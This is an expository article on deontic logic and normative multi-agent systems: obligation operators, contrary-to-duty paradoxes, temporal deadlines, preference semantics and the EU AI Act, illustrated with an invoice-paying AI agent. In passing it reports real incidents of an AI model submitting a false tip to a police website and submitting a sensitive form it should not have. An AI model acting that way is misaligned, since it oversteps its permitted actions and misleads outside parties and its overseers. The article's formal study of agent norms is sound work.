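# Deontic logic and normative multi-agent systems for specifying the obligations of AI agents

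## What is an obligation in logic, and how does it differ from a rule about the order of events?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from something being obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, meaning "that which is binding". Scholars were comparing "must" with "necessarily" and "may" with "possibly" as early as the tenth century, but the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the first workable symbolic system in the journal *Mind* in 1951. Computer scientists later applied the subject to systems of interacting programs. A normative multi-agent system is a system of agents under explicit norms, which the agents can reason about and can also break. A norm here is a rule about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, or about what counts as what, and it stays in force even when an agent violates it.

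Some duties arise only because someone has broken another duty. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. The police objected to the tip and also called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Nobody would have owed the city a report if the model had not sent the tip.

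A smaller case of the same shape fits into a few symbols. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices under three norms:

- N1: the agent must not pay an invoice without approval.
- N2: if it has violated N1, it must notify the finance officer within three steps.
- N3: it may pay without approval while a declared emergency lasts.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logicians write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*", where *p* is any sentence that can be true or false, such as "the agent notifies the finance officer". P*p* means that *p* is permissible, and F*p* that it is forbidden. Only one of these operators has to be basic. With O as the starting point and ¬ for "not", the other two are definitions:

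P*p* = ¬O¬*p*

F*p* = O¬*p*

So a thing is permissible when its negation is not obligatory, and forbidden when its negation is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) finds versions of this scheme as far back as Ockham, and quite explicitly in Leibniz. The scheme also divides all propositions into the obligatory, the forbidden and the optional, where a proposition is optional if neither it nor its negation is obligatory. Under N1 to N3, paying an approved invoice is optional. None of these norms requires the agent to pay anybody, and an agent that did nothing all year would violate none of them.

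The definition of P makes an act permissible if no norm forbids it, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. In the Philadelphia case, ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Form submissions were therefore permissible in this sense unless another norm forbade them. The definition does not capture explicit permissions such as N3, which overrides a prohibition.

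The simplest full system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It takes ordinary propositional logic and adds two axioms and a rule:

K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*)

D: O*p* → P*p*

Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, then O*p* is a theorem.

Under axiom K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if it is obligatory that the agent records a payment whenever it makes one, and obligatory that it makes one, then it is obligatory that it records one. Under axiom D, whatever is obligatory is permissible. By the definition of P, this is equivalent to O*p* → ¬O¬*p*, which rules out conflicting duties. Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, including that the agent either pays or does not pay, which sounds odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this rule mostly as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family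 of logics, and regards all three principles as open to challenge. D is perhaps the easiest to doubt, because an agent whose two managers give it contradictory orders seems to have two conflicting duties, but in SDL it is a contradiction to say so.

K and necessitation together imply that if something is obligatory, so is everything that follows logically from it. If *p* → *q* is a theorem, necessitation gives O(*p* → *q*), and K then gives O*p* → O*q*. For example, "the agent notifies the officer" entails "the agent notifies the officer or deletes the ledger", so an agent with a duty to notify the officer also has a duty to notify the officer or delete the ledger. This is one of several paradoxes in the system.

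What makes a sentence of the form O*p* true? The usual answer uses possible worlds, a possible world being a complete way things could be. From the standpoint of each world, some worlds are acceptable, or ideal: everything that is obligatory here happens there. Then:

O*p* is true at a world if *p* is true at every world acceptable from it.

P*p* is true at a world if *p* is true at one or more worlds acceptable from it.

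The one condition, called seriality, is that every world must have at least one acceptable world. Axiom D follows because if *p* holds in all the acceptable worlds, and there is at least one, then *p* holds in some acceptable world. Without seriality, a world could have no acceptable worlds. Every obligation would then be true there, including both O*p* and O¬*p*, because there would be no counterexample, and nothing would be permissible.

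O*p* → *p* is not a law of SDL, because the semantics does not require a world to be acceptable from its own standpoint. Let *u* stand for "the agent pays without approval". At a world where *u* is true, the acceptable worlds are still the ones where *u* is false, so O¬*u* is also true. Ordinary speech likewise allows an act to be both done and prohibited. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists, among other behaviours, Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have", a phrase that would otherwise make no sense. The philosopher Ernst Mally's earlier system, of 1926, failed on this point. Karl Menger showed that in it "*A* ought to be the case" is equivalent to "*A* is the case", so no obligation could ever be violated.

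A book chapter also titled *Deontic Logic* calls the "standard" in SDL's name a misnomer, because logicians no longer consider the system a standard. It notes that critics faulted SDL for how it handles duties that follow a violation.

### Runs and the order of events

Engineers who specify the behaviour of software often begin somewhere else, with sequences. A run is one sequence of states and actions of a system, such as the tool calls of an agent (its requests to outside programs) in order. Four short runs of the invoice agent, with steps numbered from 0, are enough to show where the difficulties lie:

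- R1: approve, pay.
- R2: pay, notify.
- R3: pay, no notice.
- R4: emergency, pay.

The approval in R1 comes from someone with the authority to give it, and the emergency in R4 begins at step 0 and continues at step 1. Each run is assumed to idle forever after the listed events, because linear temporal logic (LTL), the usual language for such properties, works with sequences in which every state has a successor.

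A formula of LTL is true or false of a single run. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, a paper on whether LTL is fit to represent legal norms, sets out the truth conditions of its operators. Applied to the invoice agent, they come to this:

- X notify ("next"): the agent notifies the officer at the next step.
- G ¬pay ("always", or "globally"): the agent does not pay now or at any later step.
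- F notify ("eventually"): the agent notifies the officer now or at some later step.
- ¬pay U approve ("until"): approval comes at some step, and the agent does not pay at any step before it.

Evaluated from step 0, the first and third formulas are true only of R2, and the fourth is true only of R1. The second is false of all four runs, since each contains a payment.

In deontic logic, F pay means that payment is forbidden, but in temporal logic it means that payment will eventually happen. Writing the prohibition as O¬pay, as Governatori does, removes the ambiguity.

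The two logics are similar enough that "always" can be mistaken for "must". G*p* ("always *p*") is equivalent to ¬F¬*p* (with F for "eventually"), just as O*p* is equivalent to ¬P¬*p*. Governatori also points out that both logics require seriality, the condition behind axiom D. In LTL every state has a next state, and in deontic logic every world has an acceptable world. G*p* → F*p* therefore holds in LTL, as O*p* → P*p* does in deontic logic.

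In LTL, G covers the present step as well as the later ones, so G*p* → *p* is a law. Its counterpart O*p* → *p* is not a law of SDL. G¬pay therefore contradicts pay, but O¬pay is consistent with pay, and together they describe a violation. For Governatori, the important difference between norms and other constraints is that an agent can break a norm without making the description of the system inconsistent.

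### Conditions and deadlines

Two of the invoice agent's three norms contain an explicit condition, and N2 also has a time limit. A conditional obligation is a duty that holds given some circumstance. Many logicians write it with a two-place operator, O(*q* | *p*), "*q* is obligatory given *p*", because neither of the forms available in SDL, *p* → O*q* and O(*p* → *q*), behaves quite as it should. When the circumstance is a breach, the duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which the logicians van der Torre and Tan define as one that is in force only if another obligation has been violated. N2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation triggered by a violation of N1, the primary obligation.

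The wording of N2's condition affects when a notice is due. Logicians commonly write a contrary-to-duty pair as O*p* and ¬*p* → O*q*, so that the second duty depends only on the act. Governatori objects that a norm meant to remedy a breach should depend on the breach. In his fictional privacy act, a body that has illegally collected personal information can make amends by destroying it before anyone looks at it. Under the common form, a body that had collected the information lawfully would have to destroy it too. R4 raises the same problem for the invoice agent. The agent pays without approval, but N3 permits the payment, so there is no violation and no notice is due. If N2 began "if it has paid without approval", the agent would have to send a notice even though the payment was permitted.

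An obligation comes into force at some moment and stays in force for an interval. Governatori distinguishes maintenance obligations, whose content must hold at every instant of the interval, from achievement obligations, whose content must hold at least once during it. Prohibitions are naturally maintenance obligations. For example, N1 requires that the agent not pay, and it is in force until approval arrives, except during an emergency. N2 is an achievement obligation, since a single notice at any step of the interval is enough.

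A deadline is the end of that interval. An agent violates a maintenance obligation as soon as the content fails to hold, even if time remains in the interval. It violates an achievement obligation only if the interval ends and the content has never held during it. In R3, the agent breaches N1 at step 0, but it breaches N2 only once step 3 has passed without a notice. Without the words "within three steps", N2's interval would never end, and no finite log of the agent's actions could prove a violation, because the agent might still give notice later.

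A deadline also needs a starting point, as the Philadelphia case shows. According to ABC News, the model sent its tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, and the police heard of it on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip and nine days after the discovery. A duty to report within two weeks would have been broken if the period began at the tip, but kept if it began at the discovery. The police complained of slow detection as well as slow reporting, so they were evidently counting from the tip. N2's three steps likewise begin at the violation, whether or not anyone has noticed the payment. N2 leaves open whether a notice at step 5 is still due after the deadline has passed, which a careful drafter would want to settle.

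### Approval before payment

Much of N1 looks like a rule about order, that approval comes before payment. LTL can express that rule without any notion of duty. The "until" formula ¬pay U approve is slightly too strong, because it is false of a run in which nobody ever approves anything and the agent never pays, and such a run does not break the rule. The weak form of "until", written W, allows for this. ¬pay W approve is true if either ¬pay U approve or G¬pay is true. The table compares this formula with the norms.

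| Run | Steps | N1 | N2 | ¬pay W approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | approve, pay | kept | not triggered | true |
| R2 | pay, notify | violated at step 0 | fulfilled at step 1 | false |
| R3 | pay, no notice | violated at step 0 | violated once step 3 has passed | false |
| R4 | emergency, pay | not violated, because N3 permits the payment | not triggered | false |

An engineer could handle the last row by writing the emergency into the formula, but R2 and R3 are harder. The formula is true only if approval comes at some step with no payment before it, or if the agent never pays. Both runs begin with a payment and no approval at step 0. Any later approval would have that payment before it, and the agent has already paid, so nothing that happens afterwards can make the formula true. Computer scientists call this kind of property a safety property: if a run violates it, some finite beginning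 of the run already guarantees the violation, however the run continues.

After that first payment, the agent might report itself at once, hide the entry, or pay forty more invoices that nobody has seen. The formula is equally false for all of these continuations. It correctly tests whether the agent ever paid before approval, but it gives no guidance on what the agent should do at step 1, because none of the agent's remaining choices can make the formula true.

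N2 does distinguish the continuations. Governatori would call R2 weakly compliant, provided that the notice counts as compensation for the unapproved payment, because the outcome is less good than if the agent had waited but still legal. R3 is not even weakly compliant. A finance officer who read the two logs would be unlikely to treat them alike either. To express the difference between R2 and R3, a specification might need a concept of obligation that still applies after it has been violated, or it might need only a longer formula about the order of events.

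## Why do duties that follow a violation break the simplest logic of obligation?

Standard deontic logic has no trouble describing a single violation, because O¬*u* and *u* can both be true. The trouble starts when another norm tells the violator what to do next. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
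2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Sentence 1 is the primary obligation, and sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Sentence 3 is sensible because neighbours who expect Jones may not look for help elsewhere. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the other three.

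### The contradiction

Let *g* stand for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation puts O where "ought" appears in the English, so O governs the whole conditional in sentence 2 but only the second half of sentence 3. Besides the axioms, the derivation needs only modus ponens, the rule that *q* follows from *p* and *p* → *q*.

1. O*g* (premise)
2. O(*g* → *t*) (premise)
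3. ¬*g* → O¬*t* (premise)
4. ¬*g* (premise)
5. O*g* → O*t* (from 2, by axiom K and modus ponens)
6. O*t* (from 1 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. O¬*t* (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
8. P*t* (from 6, by axiom D and modus ponens)
9. ¬O¬*t* (from 8, by the definition of P)

Lines 7 and 9 contradict each other. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) makes the same point in terms of worlds, explaining that contradictory duties would leave no ideal world, but seriality requires at least one.

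The first three premises cause a problem even without the fourth. Lines 1 and 2 imply ¬O¬*t*, which together with line 3 implies *g*. In SDL, then, three norms about what Jones ought to do imply that he does it. Mally's 1926 system had this defect for every obligation, and SDL has it for some sets of obligations.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why few people simply drop axiom D, even though it was already open to doubt. O*t* and O¬*t* would both remain, as though Jones faced a dilemma, but it is fairly obvious that he should not announce his arrival if he is staying at home. Worse, K and necessitation would then make everything obligatory. For any *r*, *t* → (¬*t* → *r*) is a logical truth, so O*t* and O¬*t* together yield O*r*.

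### Giving both conditionals the same form

The literal translation gives sentences 2 and 3 different logical forms, although both state what Jones ought to do if some condition holds. McNamara and Prakken report in their *Introduction* to the field that the logicians Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn argued the two sentences should have the same form. SDL can give them the same form in two ways.

Suppose O governs the whole conditional in both conditional sentences. Sentence 3 then becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), which follows from O*g*. In propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so *g* entails ¬*g* → ¬*t*, and anything entailed by something obligatory is also obligatory. By the same reasoning, O*g* yields O(¬*g* → *t*), and even an obligation that if Jones does not go, he burns his neighbours' house down. Because every primary obligation yields such a formula along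 with its opposite, the formula cannot express what Jones in particular should do if he stays at home.

If O instead applies only to the second half of each conditional, sentence 2 becomes *g* → O*t*, which follows from ¬*g*. The fact that Jones stays at home would then establish what he would have had to do if he had gone. The table also includes the remaining combination, in which both conditionals are redundant.

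| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Consistent? | Redundant sentence | Duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | no | none | to tell, and not to tell |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | yes | 3, from 1 | to tell |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | yes | 2, from 4 | not to tell |
| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | yes | 2, from 4, and 3, from 1 | none |

A good formalisation has to be consistent, keep the four sentences independent, and give a usable duty to someone who has already violated another. The second row fails the last requirement as badly as the first, since it implies that Jones should say he is coming when he is not. Only the third row yields the right duty for Jones, but it makes sentence 2 redundant.

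Even the third row has a flaw, which Prakken and Sergot named the "pragmatic oddity". O*g* and O¬*t* imply O(*g* ∧ ¬*t*), so Jones ought to go and not say he is going, which sentence 2 was meant to exclude. The invoice agent has the same problem. If *n* means "the agent notifies the finance officer", and we ignore the emergency exception and the deadline, N1 is O¬*u* and N2 is *u* → O*n*. After an unapproved payment, these norms correctly imply O*n* without contradiction, but they also imply O(¬*u* ∧ *n*), so in every ideal world the agent reports a payment it never made. If the company adds a rule against false alarms, O(¬*u* → ¬*n*), the norms have the same form as Chisholm's set, and after an unapproved payment the agent both must and must not notify the officer.

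The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones listed nine requirements, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Besides those already mentioned, a formalisation should be able to represent that a violation has occurred, and it should work for examples that involve neither action nor time. The last requirement rules out solutions that depend on timing. The invoice agent's notice comes after the payment, so one could try to avoid a conflict by giving the two duties different dates. That order doesn't hold in Chisholm's example, where Jones would have to telephone before setting out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* also gives a variant of an example from Prakken and Sergot with no sequence of events. In it, there ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood; if there are none, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought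 to be signs; and there are dogs.

### Two ways of detaching a duty

Behind the contradiction are two patterns of inference, both of which look reasonable. Each starts from a conditional obligation O(*q* | *p*) and detaches an unconditional one:

- Factual detachment: from *p* and O(*q* | *p*), infer O*q*.
- Deontic detachment: from O*p* and O(*q* | *p*), infer O*q*.

Jones does not go, and if he does not go he ought not to tell, so by factual detachment he ought not to tell. But he ought to go, and if he goes he ought to tell, so by deontic detachment he ought to tell. Both inferences are valid in SDL because the literal translation uses two forms of conditional. The form *p* → O*q* supports factual detachment, and the form O(*p* → *q*) supports deontic detachment.

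According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers tended to split over whether to keep factual or deontic detachment. Those who keep factual detachment hold that sentence 2 describes only what happens when things go well. Ideally, Jones ought to tell his neighbours, but that ideal does not determine what he ought to do if he is staying at home. The weakness of this view is that duties change too easily, because the fact that Jones will not go is enough to replace one duty with another even while he can still go. Those who keep deontic detachment answer that a person cannot escape a duty by planning to violate the duty it depends on. They then have to explain what purpose a contrary-to-duty norm serves if nobody can ever detach a duty from it. A common compromise allows factual detachment only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it.

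The compromise suits the invoice agent fairly well, because an unapproved payment that has left the account is settled. It suits Chisholm's example less well because, as McNamara and Prakken point out, Jones's decision not to go does not make it impossible for him to go while there is still time to telephone.

Almost everybody accepts that neither of SDL's two forms is adequate. Loewer and Belzer say in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that philosophers took Chisholm's paradox to show that a two-place operator was needed, and that two quite different kinds emerged. Proposals continue to appear, such as *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025), which treats obligations as constraints in a logic programming language.

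### Gentle murder

James Forrester published a sharper puzzle in 1984. In it, the law forbids Smith to murder Jones. Under the law, a violent murder is also worse than a gentle one, so if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently. Let *m* stand for "Smith murders Jones" and *k* for "Smith murders Jones gently".

1. O¬*m* (premise)
2. *m* → O*k* (premise)
3. *m* (premise)
4. O*k* (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)
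5. *k* → *m* (a gentle murder is a murder)
6. O*k* → O*m* (from 5, because what an obligation entails is itself obligatory)
7. O*m* (from 4 and 6, by modus ponens)
8. ¬O¬*m* (from 7, by axiom D and the definition of P)

Lines 1 and 8 contradict each other, and line 7 would be startling even without the contradiction, because it means that Smith has a duty to murder Jones. This example has no counterpart to Chisholm's second sentence. A prohibition, one contrary-to-duty norm and a violation are enough, provided that fulfilling the contrary-to-duty norm involves breaking the prohibition. A company could easily write such a norm for its invoice agent, such as "any unapproved payment must at least be an unapproved payment by reversible transfer."

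Forrester's version begins from O(*m* → *k*) and uses the principle O(*p* → *q*) → (*p* → O*q*) to reach line 2. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, lists this principle as standard, but it is not a law of SDL. Adding it would make everything obligatory after a single murder, because O¬*m* entails O(*m* → *q*) for every *q*. McNamara and Prakken avoid the problem by starting from line 2, as the derivation above does.

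Forrester suspected the step to line 6, and other examples also count against the rule it uses. In Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958, someone ought to help a man who has been robbed. Helping a robbed man entails that somebody robbed him, so the robbery would be obligatory too. But the same rule lets us infer a ban on gentle murder from a ban on murder, and a ban on unapproved payments to one particular supplier from N1. A logic without the rule needs another way to recover these inferences. Rejecting the rule might not help with Jones's case either, because a logician could block it by giving up necessitation alone, and Chisholm's derivation doesn't use necessitation.

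Another reply keeps the rule and attributes the paradox to a confusion of scope. *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder* (Sinnott-Armstrong 1985) takes this approach. McNamara and Prakken describe a version inspired by Hector-Neri Castañeda, in which only the gentleness falls within the scope of the obligation. Given that Smith is murdering Jones, the obligation is that the act be gentle, not that there be a gentle murder. "The act is gentle" does not entail "Smith murders Jones", so line 6 does not apply.

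This is a persuasive reading of the English. When people tell a driver who will speed anyway to speed carefully, they are not recommending speeding. But the reply is harder to reconcile with ideal worlds, because if no ideal world contains the murder, it is unclear which act has to be gentle there. If "that act is gentle" is true only in worlds where the act exists, then the act has to exist in every ideal world, and the defender must explain how the same act could have been something other than a murder. If the sentence is true by default wherever the act is missing, then so is "that act is violent", which makes violence as obligatory as gentleness.

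Pasek (1992), in *Prescriptive obligation and Forrester's Paradox*, constructed a more general version of the puzzle, found problems in Sinnott-Armstrong's solution, and proposed to improve it. Forrester thought that his principle about conditionals blocked any scope solution, but this objection is weak because the principle has serious problems of its own. Joaquin finds no consensus on the right answer and argues that the puzzle is ill-formed because O should apply to imperatives such as "stop", not to descriptions of actions.

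The scope reply is probably right about adverbs, but it does not extend to Chisholm's puzzle, where the two duties concern different acts, going and telling, and there is no adverb to move. Moving O in Chisholm's sentences only leads from one row of the table to another. Some repairs designed for Chisholm's puzzle also fail for Forrester's. Murdering and murdering gently happen at the same moment, so assigning the duties to different times does not separate them, and McNamara and Prakken add that the duty not to kill hardly seems merely ideal.

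### The same pattern in the EU AI Act

Legislators routinely write contrary-to-duty norms. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines which logics would be needed to formalise the European Union's main law on AI. Article 16 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the systems meet the Act's requirements. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a system it has already placed on the market does not conform, Article 20(1) requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, others such as the organisations using the system.

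Lawniczak and Benzmüller arrange this as a Chisholm set: systems ought to comply; it ought to be that if a system does not comply, its provider takes corrective action; if it does comply, the provider must not take corrective action; and a particular system does not comply. They say that SDL becomes inconsistent in such situations, but that depends on whether "ought" applies to a whole conditional or only to its consequent. Taken literally, their wording matches the last row of the table, which is consistent in SDL but implies no duty to correct anything. The contradiction appears if the two conditionals swap forms, as in Chisholm's original.

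The third sentence of the set is also a doubtful reading of the law. Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" may be better than "must not", and Article 20 does not prohibit a provider from improving a system that already complies. Without that prohibition, Articles 16 and 20 resemble N1 and N2. They don't produce a contradiction, but they lead to the odd conclusion that the system ought to comply and that its provider ought to be correcting it. Article 20 also depends on what the provider has reason to believe. A provider with good grounds to suspect that a system doesn't comply has to act even if the system turns out to have complied all along, and in that case the duty does not follow a violation.

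Article 36(4) assigns the second duty to someone other than the violator. Notified bodies are organisations that assess whether AI systems conform to the Act. If one of them no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, the public authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. SDL cannot express that this duty falls on the authority rather than the body, because its operator O does not indicate whose obligation it is.

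SDL was adequate for the prohibited practices in Article 5, which Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. For Articles 16 and 20, they used Carmo and Jones's logic, which has a two-place operator and separates ideal from actual duties. With this logic, the software confirmed that the encoding was consistent, proved the intended conclusions and found counterexamples to the incorrect ones.

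## How do later logics state what is owed after a violation?

Once Jones has stayed at home, or the invoice agent has paid without approval, a usable logic should derive the duty that now applies without contradicting the original one. Logicians have tried giving duties dates, marking violations explicitly, ranking imperfect worlds, and treating norms as rules instead of as sentences that are true or false.

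### Dating the obligations

The smallest change keeps most of SDL and attaches times to duties. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the time at which a duty is in force from the time at which the agent must act on it. For example, a patient can have a duty today to be at the dentist's tomorrow. If O₁*p* means that *p* is obligatory at time 1, then O₁*p* and O₂¬*p* do not contradict each other, because duties can change.

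An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this idea. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturday. If you keep the promise, you ought not to apologise on Saturday, and if you break it, you ought to. On Monday, you ought to help and ought not to apologise. Once Friday has passed without your help, the broken promise is settled, and you ought to apologise. The duty to help has lapsed because you can no longer fulfil it, so you never have the odd joint duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it. The same pattern holds for the invoice agent, even with its rule against false alarms. Before the payment, it ought not to pay or to notify anyone, and after the payment, it ought to notify.

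Attaching dates to obligations works less well for Chisholm's example, where the call comes before the visit. By the time it is settled that Jones won't go, the time to call has passed, so a duty not to call can no longer guide him.

Assigning times to duties also doesn't resolve the gentle murder case, because both duties apply at the same time. Prakken and Sergot describe a similar case in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, in which a holiday cottage must have no fence, but any fence it does have must be white. A white fence breaks the first rule while satisfying the second. Timing explains how some duties replace others, but it can't be the general reason why contrary-to-duty norms are consistent.

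### Defining obligation by violation

Alan Ross Anderson proposed in 1956 to define obligation instead of taking it as basic. Stig Kanger had a similar reduction in a typescript that was circulating by 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. Write □ for "necessarily", ◇ for "possibly", and *v* for "a violation has occurred". Anderson's definition is then:

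O*p* = □(¬*p* → *v*)

*p* is obligatory if not-*p* necessarily implies a violation, *v*. Anderson thought of *v* as a sanction, but people sometimes escape punishment, so "violation" is the safer reading. However, this reading makes the definition less informative, because it is hard to say what a violation is without mentioning obligations.

One further assumption, ◇¬*v*, says that it is possible to avoid every violation. It takes over the work of axiom D. If *p* and ¬*p* were both obligatory, there would be a violation whether or not *p* was true, so □*v* would hold, contrary to the assumption. Axiom K and necessitation follow as well. Anderson's definition therefore reproduces the whole of SDL, including the contradiction in Chisholm's set:

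1. □(¬*g* → *v*) (Jones ought to go)
2. □((*g* ∧ ¬*t*) → *v*) (it ought to be that, if he goes, he tells)
3. ¬*g* → □(*t* → *v*) (if he does not go, he ought not to tell)
4. ¬*g* (he does not go)
5. □(¬*t* → *v*) (from 1 and 2)
6. □(*t* → *v*) (from 3 and 4)
7. □*v* (from 5 and 6)

Line 7 contradicts ◇¬*v*. The definition does make the cause easier to see, though. A single letter stands for every violation, so the logic can register that something has gone wrong but not which norm or how many norms are involved. Giving each norm its own letter removes the contradiction:

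□(¬*g* → *v*₁)

□((*g* ∧ ¬*t*) → *v*₂)

□((¬*g* ∧ *t*) → *v*₃)

These formulas are consistent with ¬*g*, and none of them follows from the others. If they shared one letter, *v*, the last formula would follow from the first, because staying at home would already imply *v*. Jones incurs *v*₁ by staying at home, and also *v*₃ if he says he is coming.

Computer scientists took up the idea because a program can test for a violation like any other condition. Broersen and colleagues describe dynamic deontic logic, in which an action is forbidden if it leads to a violation. Designers of learning agents have used similar markers to decide when to apply a penalty. But the formulas with separate letters do not yet give Jones a duty. They imply only that telling adds a violation. To conclude that he ought not to tell, we have to compare the worlds in which he stays at home.

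### Ranking the imperfect worlds

Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 built logics that compare situations as better or worse. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) explains the need for such comparisons with an imaginary town of cat lovers. The town forbids dogs, and it forbids fences where there is no dog, but anyone who has a dog must put up a fence. No ideal world contains a dog, so none contains a fence, and under SDL no one can have a duty to build one. Yet a house with a dog and a fence is better than a house with a dog and no fence, even though both are worse than a house without a dog.

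In these logics, a best *p*-world is a world where *p* is true and to which no other *p*-world is strictly preferable. The two-place obligation then has a simple truth condition:

O(*q* | *p*) is true if *q* is true in every best *p*-world.

An unconditional obligation O*q* is short for O(*q* | ⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so it concerns the best worlds overall. *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* (Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent) sets out three systems of this kind, which the logician Lennart Åqvist named E, F and G. System E requires only that every world be at least as good as itself. F adds that if *p* is possible, there is a best *p*-world, which rules out conflicting duties under any possible condition. G adds that the ranking is transitive and that any two worlds can be compared.

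Chisholm's example has four kinds of world, which we can rank as follows.

| World | Jones goes | Jones tells | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | best |
| B | yes | no | middle |
| C | no | no | middle |
| D | no | yes | worst |

In A, the best world, Jones goes, so O*g* is true. Of the worlds where he goes, A is better than B, so O(*t* | *g*) is true. Of the worlds where he stays at home, C is better than D, so O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) is true. If the actual world is C or D, ¬*g* is also true, so all four sentences are true together. They are also independent. Swapping C and D in the ranking, for instance, makes only O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) false.

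Factual detachment fails in this semantics. In world C, both ¬*g* and O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) are true, but O¬*t* is false, because Jones tells his neighbours in world A. Deontic detachment still works, so O*t* is true. The only unconditional duty about telling is therefore to tell, which Jones should not do if he is staying at home.

Åqvist's systems allow a duty to detach when its condition is settled, but Ciabattoni and colleagues show that this creates a worse problem, because the resulting duties can conflict. Their example, from the EU's data protection law, has the structure of Chisholm's. A company must process personal data lawfully, it must erase any data it has processed unlawfully, and a contract obliges it to keep the data it has processed lawfully. It has processed some data unlawfully. If this is true but not settled, no duty to erase the data follows. If it is settled, the company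 has a duty to erase the data and a duty to keep them. This is a contradiction in F and G, and it makes everything obligatory in E. One could answer that the duty of lawful processing no longer applies once nobody can fulfil it, but someone would then have to remove that duty from the set of norms whenever such a fact was added.

Ciabattoni and colleagues instead add a second kind of obligation, labelled with the fact that gave rise to it. A fact *p* detaches a duty to do *q* if O(*q* | *p*) and *p* are both true, *p* could have been false, and *q* could still be true or false given *p*. The company then has a detached duty to erase the data, labelled with the unlawful processing. The original duty to keep the data remains, but only as what the company ought to do given no information about what has happened.

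Carmo and Jones's logic similarly separates ideal from actual obligations. In the promise example, it yields an ideal duty to keep the promise and not apologise, and an actual duty to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to be ambiguous in this way, and asks which kind of obligation should guide action, since nobody can satisfy both. The answer is fairly clear for the detached duties of Ciabattoni and colleagues. An agent that knows what has happened should act on the duty that takes it into account.

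Rankings can handle gentle murder. The best worlds contain no murder, and the best of the worlds with a murder contain a gentle one, so O¬*m* and O(*k* | *m*) are both true and O*k* does not follow. But O(*m* | *m*) is also true, because *m* is true in the best *m*-worlds. This is absurd if read as "if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him". Prakken and Sergot suggest reading the condition as a context, meaning whatever a person takes for granted when deciding what to do. Someone choosing how to kill takes the killing for granted, but a lawmaker need not, and can still forbid it.

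Prakken and Sergot also found a problem that matters more to an engineer. Suppose the invoice agent has a standing duty not to delete the ledger. This does not imply that the agent has the same duty given an unapproved payment. The standing duty covers only the best worlds, which contain no such payment, so it implies nothing about the best of the worlds that do contain one. After one violation, the agent's unrelated duties may therefore no longer apply. They looked for conditions that would make imperfect worlds resemble better ones as far as possible, and concluded that the standard methods for building such models could not provide them.

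The proposal by Calegari and colleagues avoids this gap because it compares worlds that differ in only one respect. If keeping the ledger is better than deleting it, all else being equal, then it is also better after an unapproved payment. The method even decides between the two middle worlds in the Jones example. Going is better than staying at home if the telling is the same, so B ranks above C.

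### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took a different approach in 2000 with input/output logic. They write a norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that *x* is obligatory if *a* is the case. As *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) explains, these pairs have no truth values. This fits the common view that a norm, like a command, is neither true nor false, although a statement that something is obligatory according to a given set of norms can be either.

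The logic takes facts as input and returns duties as output. It finds the norms whose conditions follow from the facts, collects what those norms require, and adds everything that follows from those requirements. The versions with reuse also treat these duties as if the agent had fulfilled them, so that they can trigger further norms. Unlike in Åqvist's systems, a fact does not automatically become a duty.

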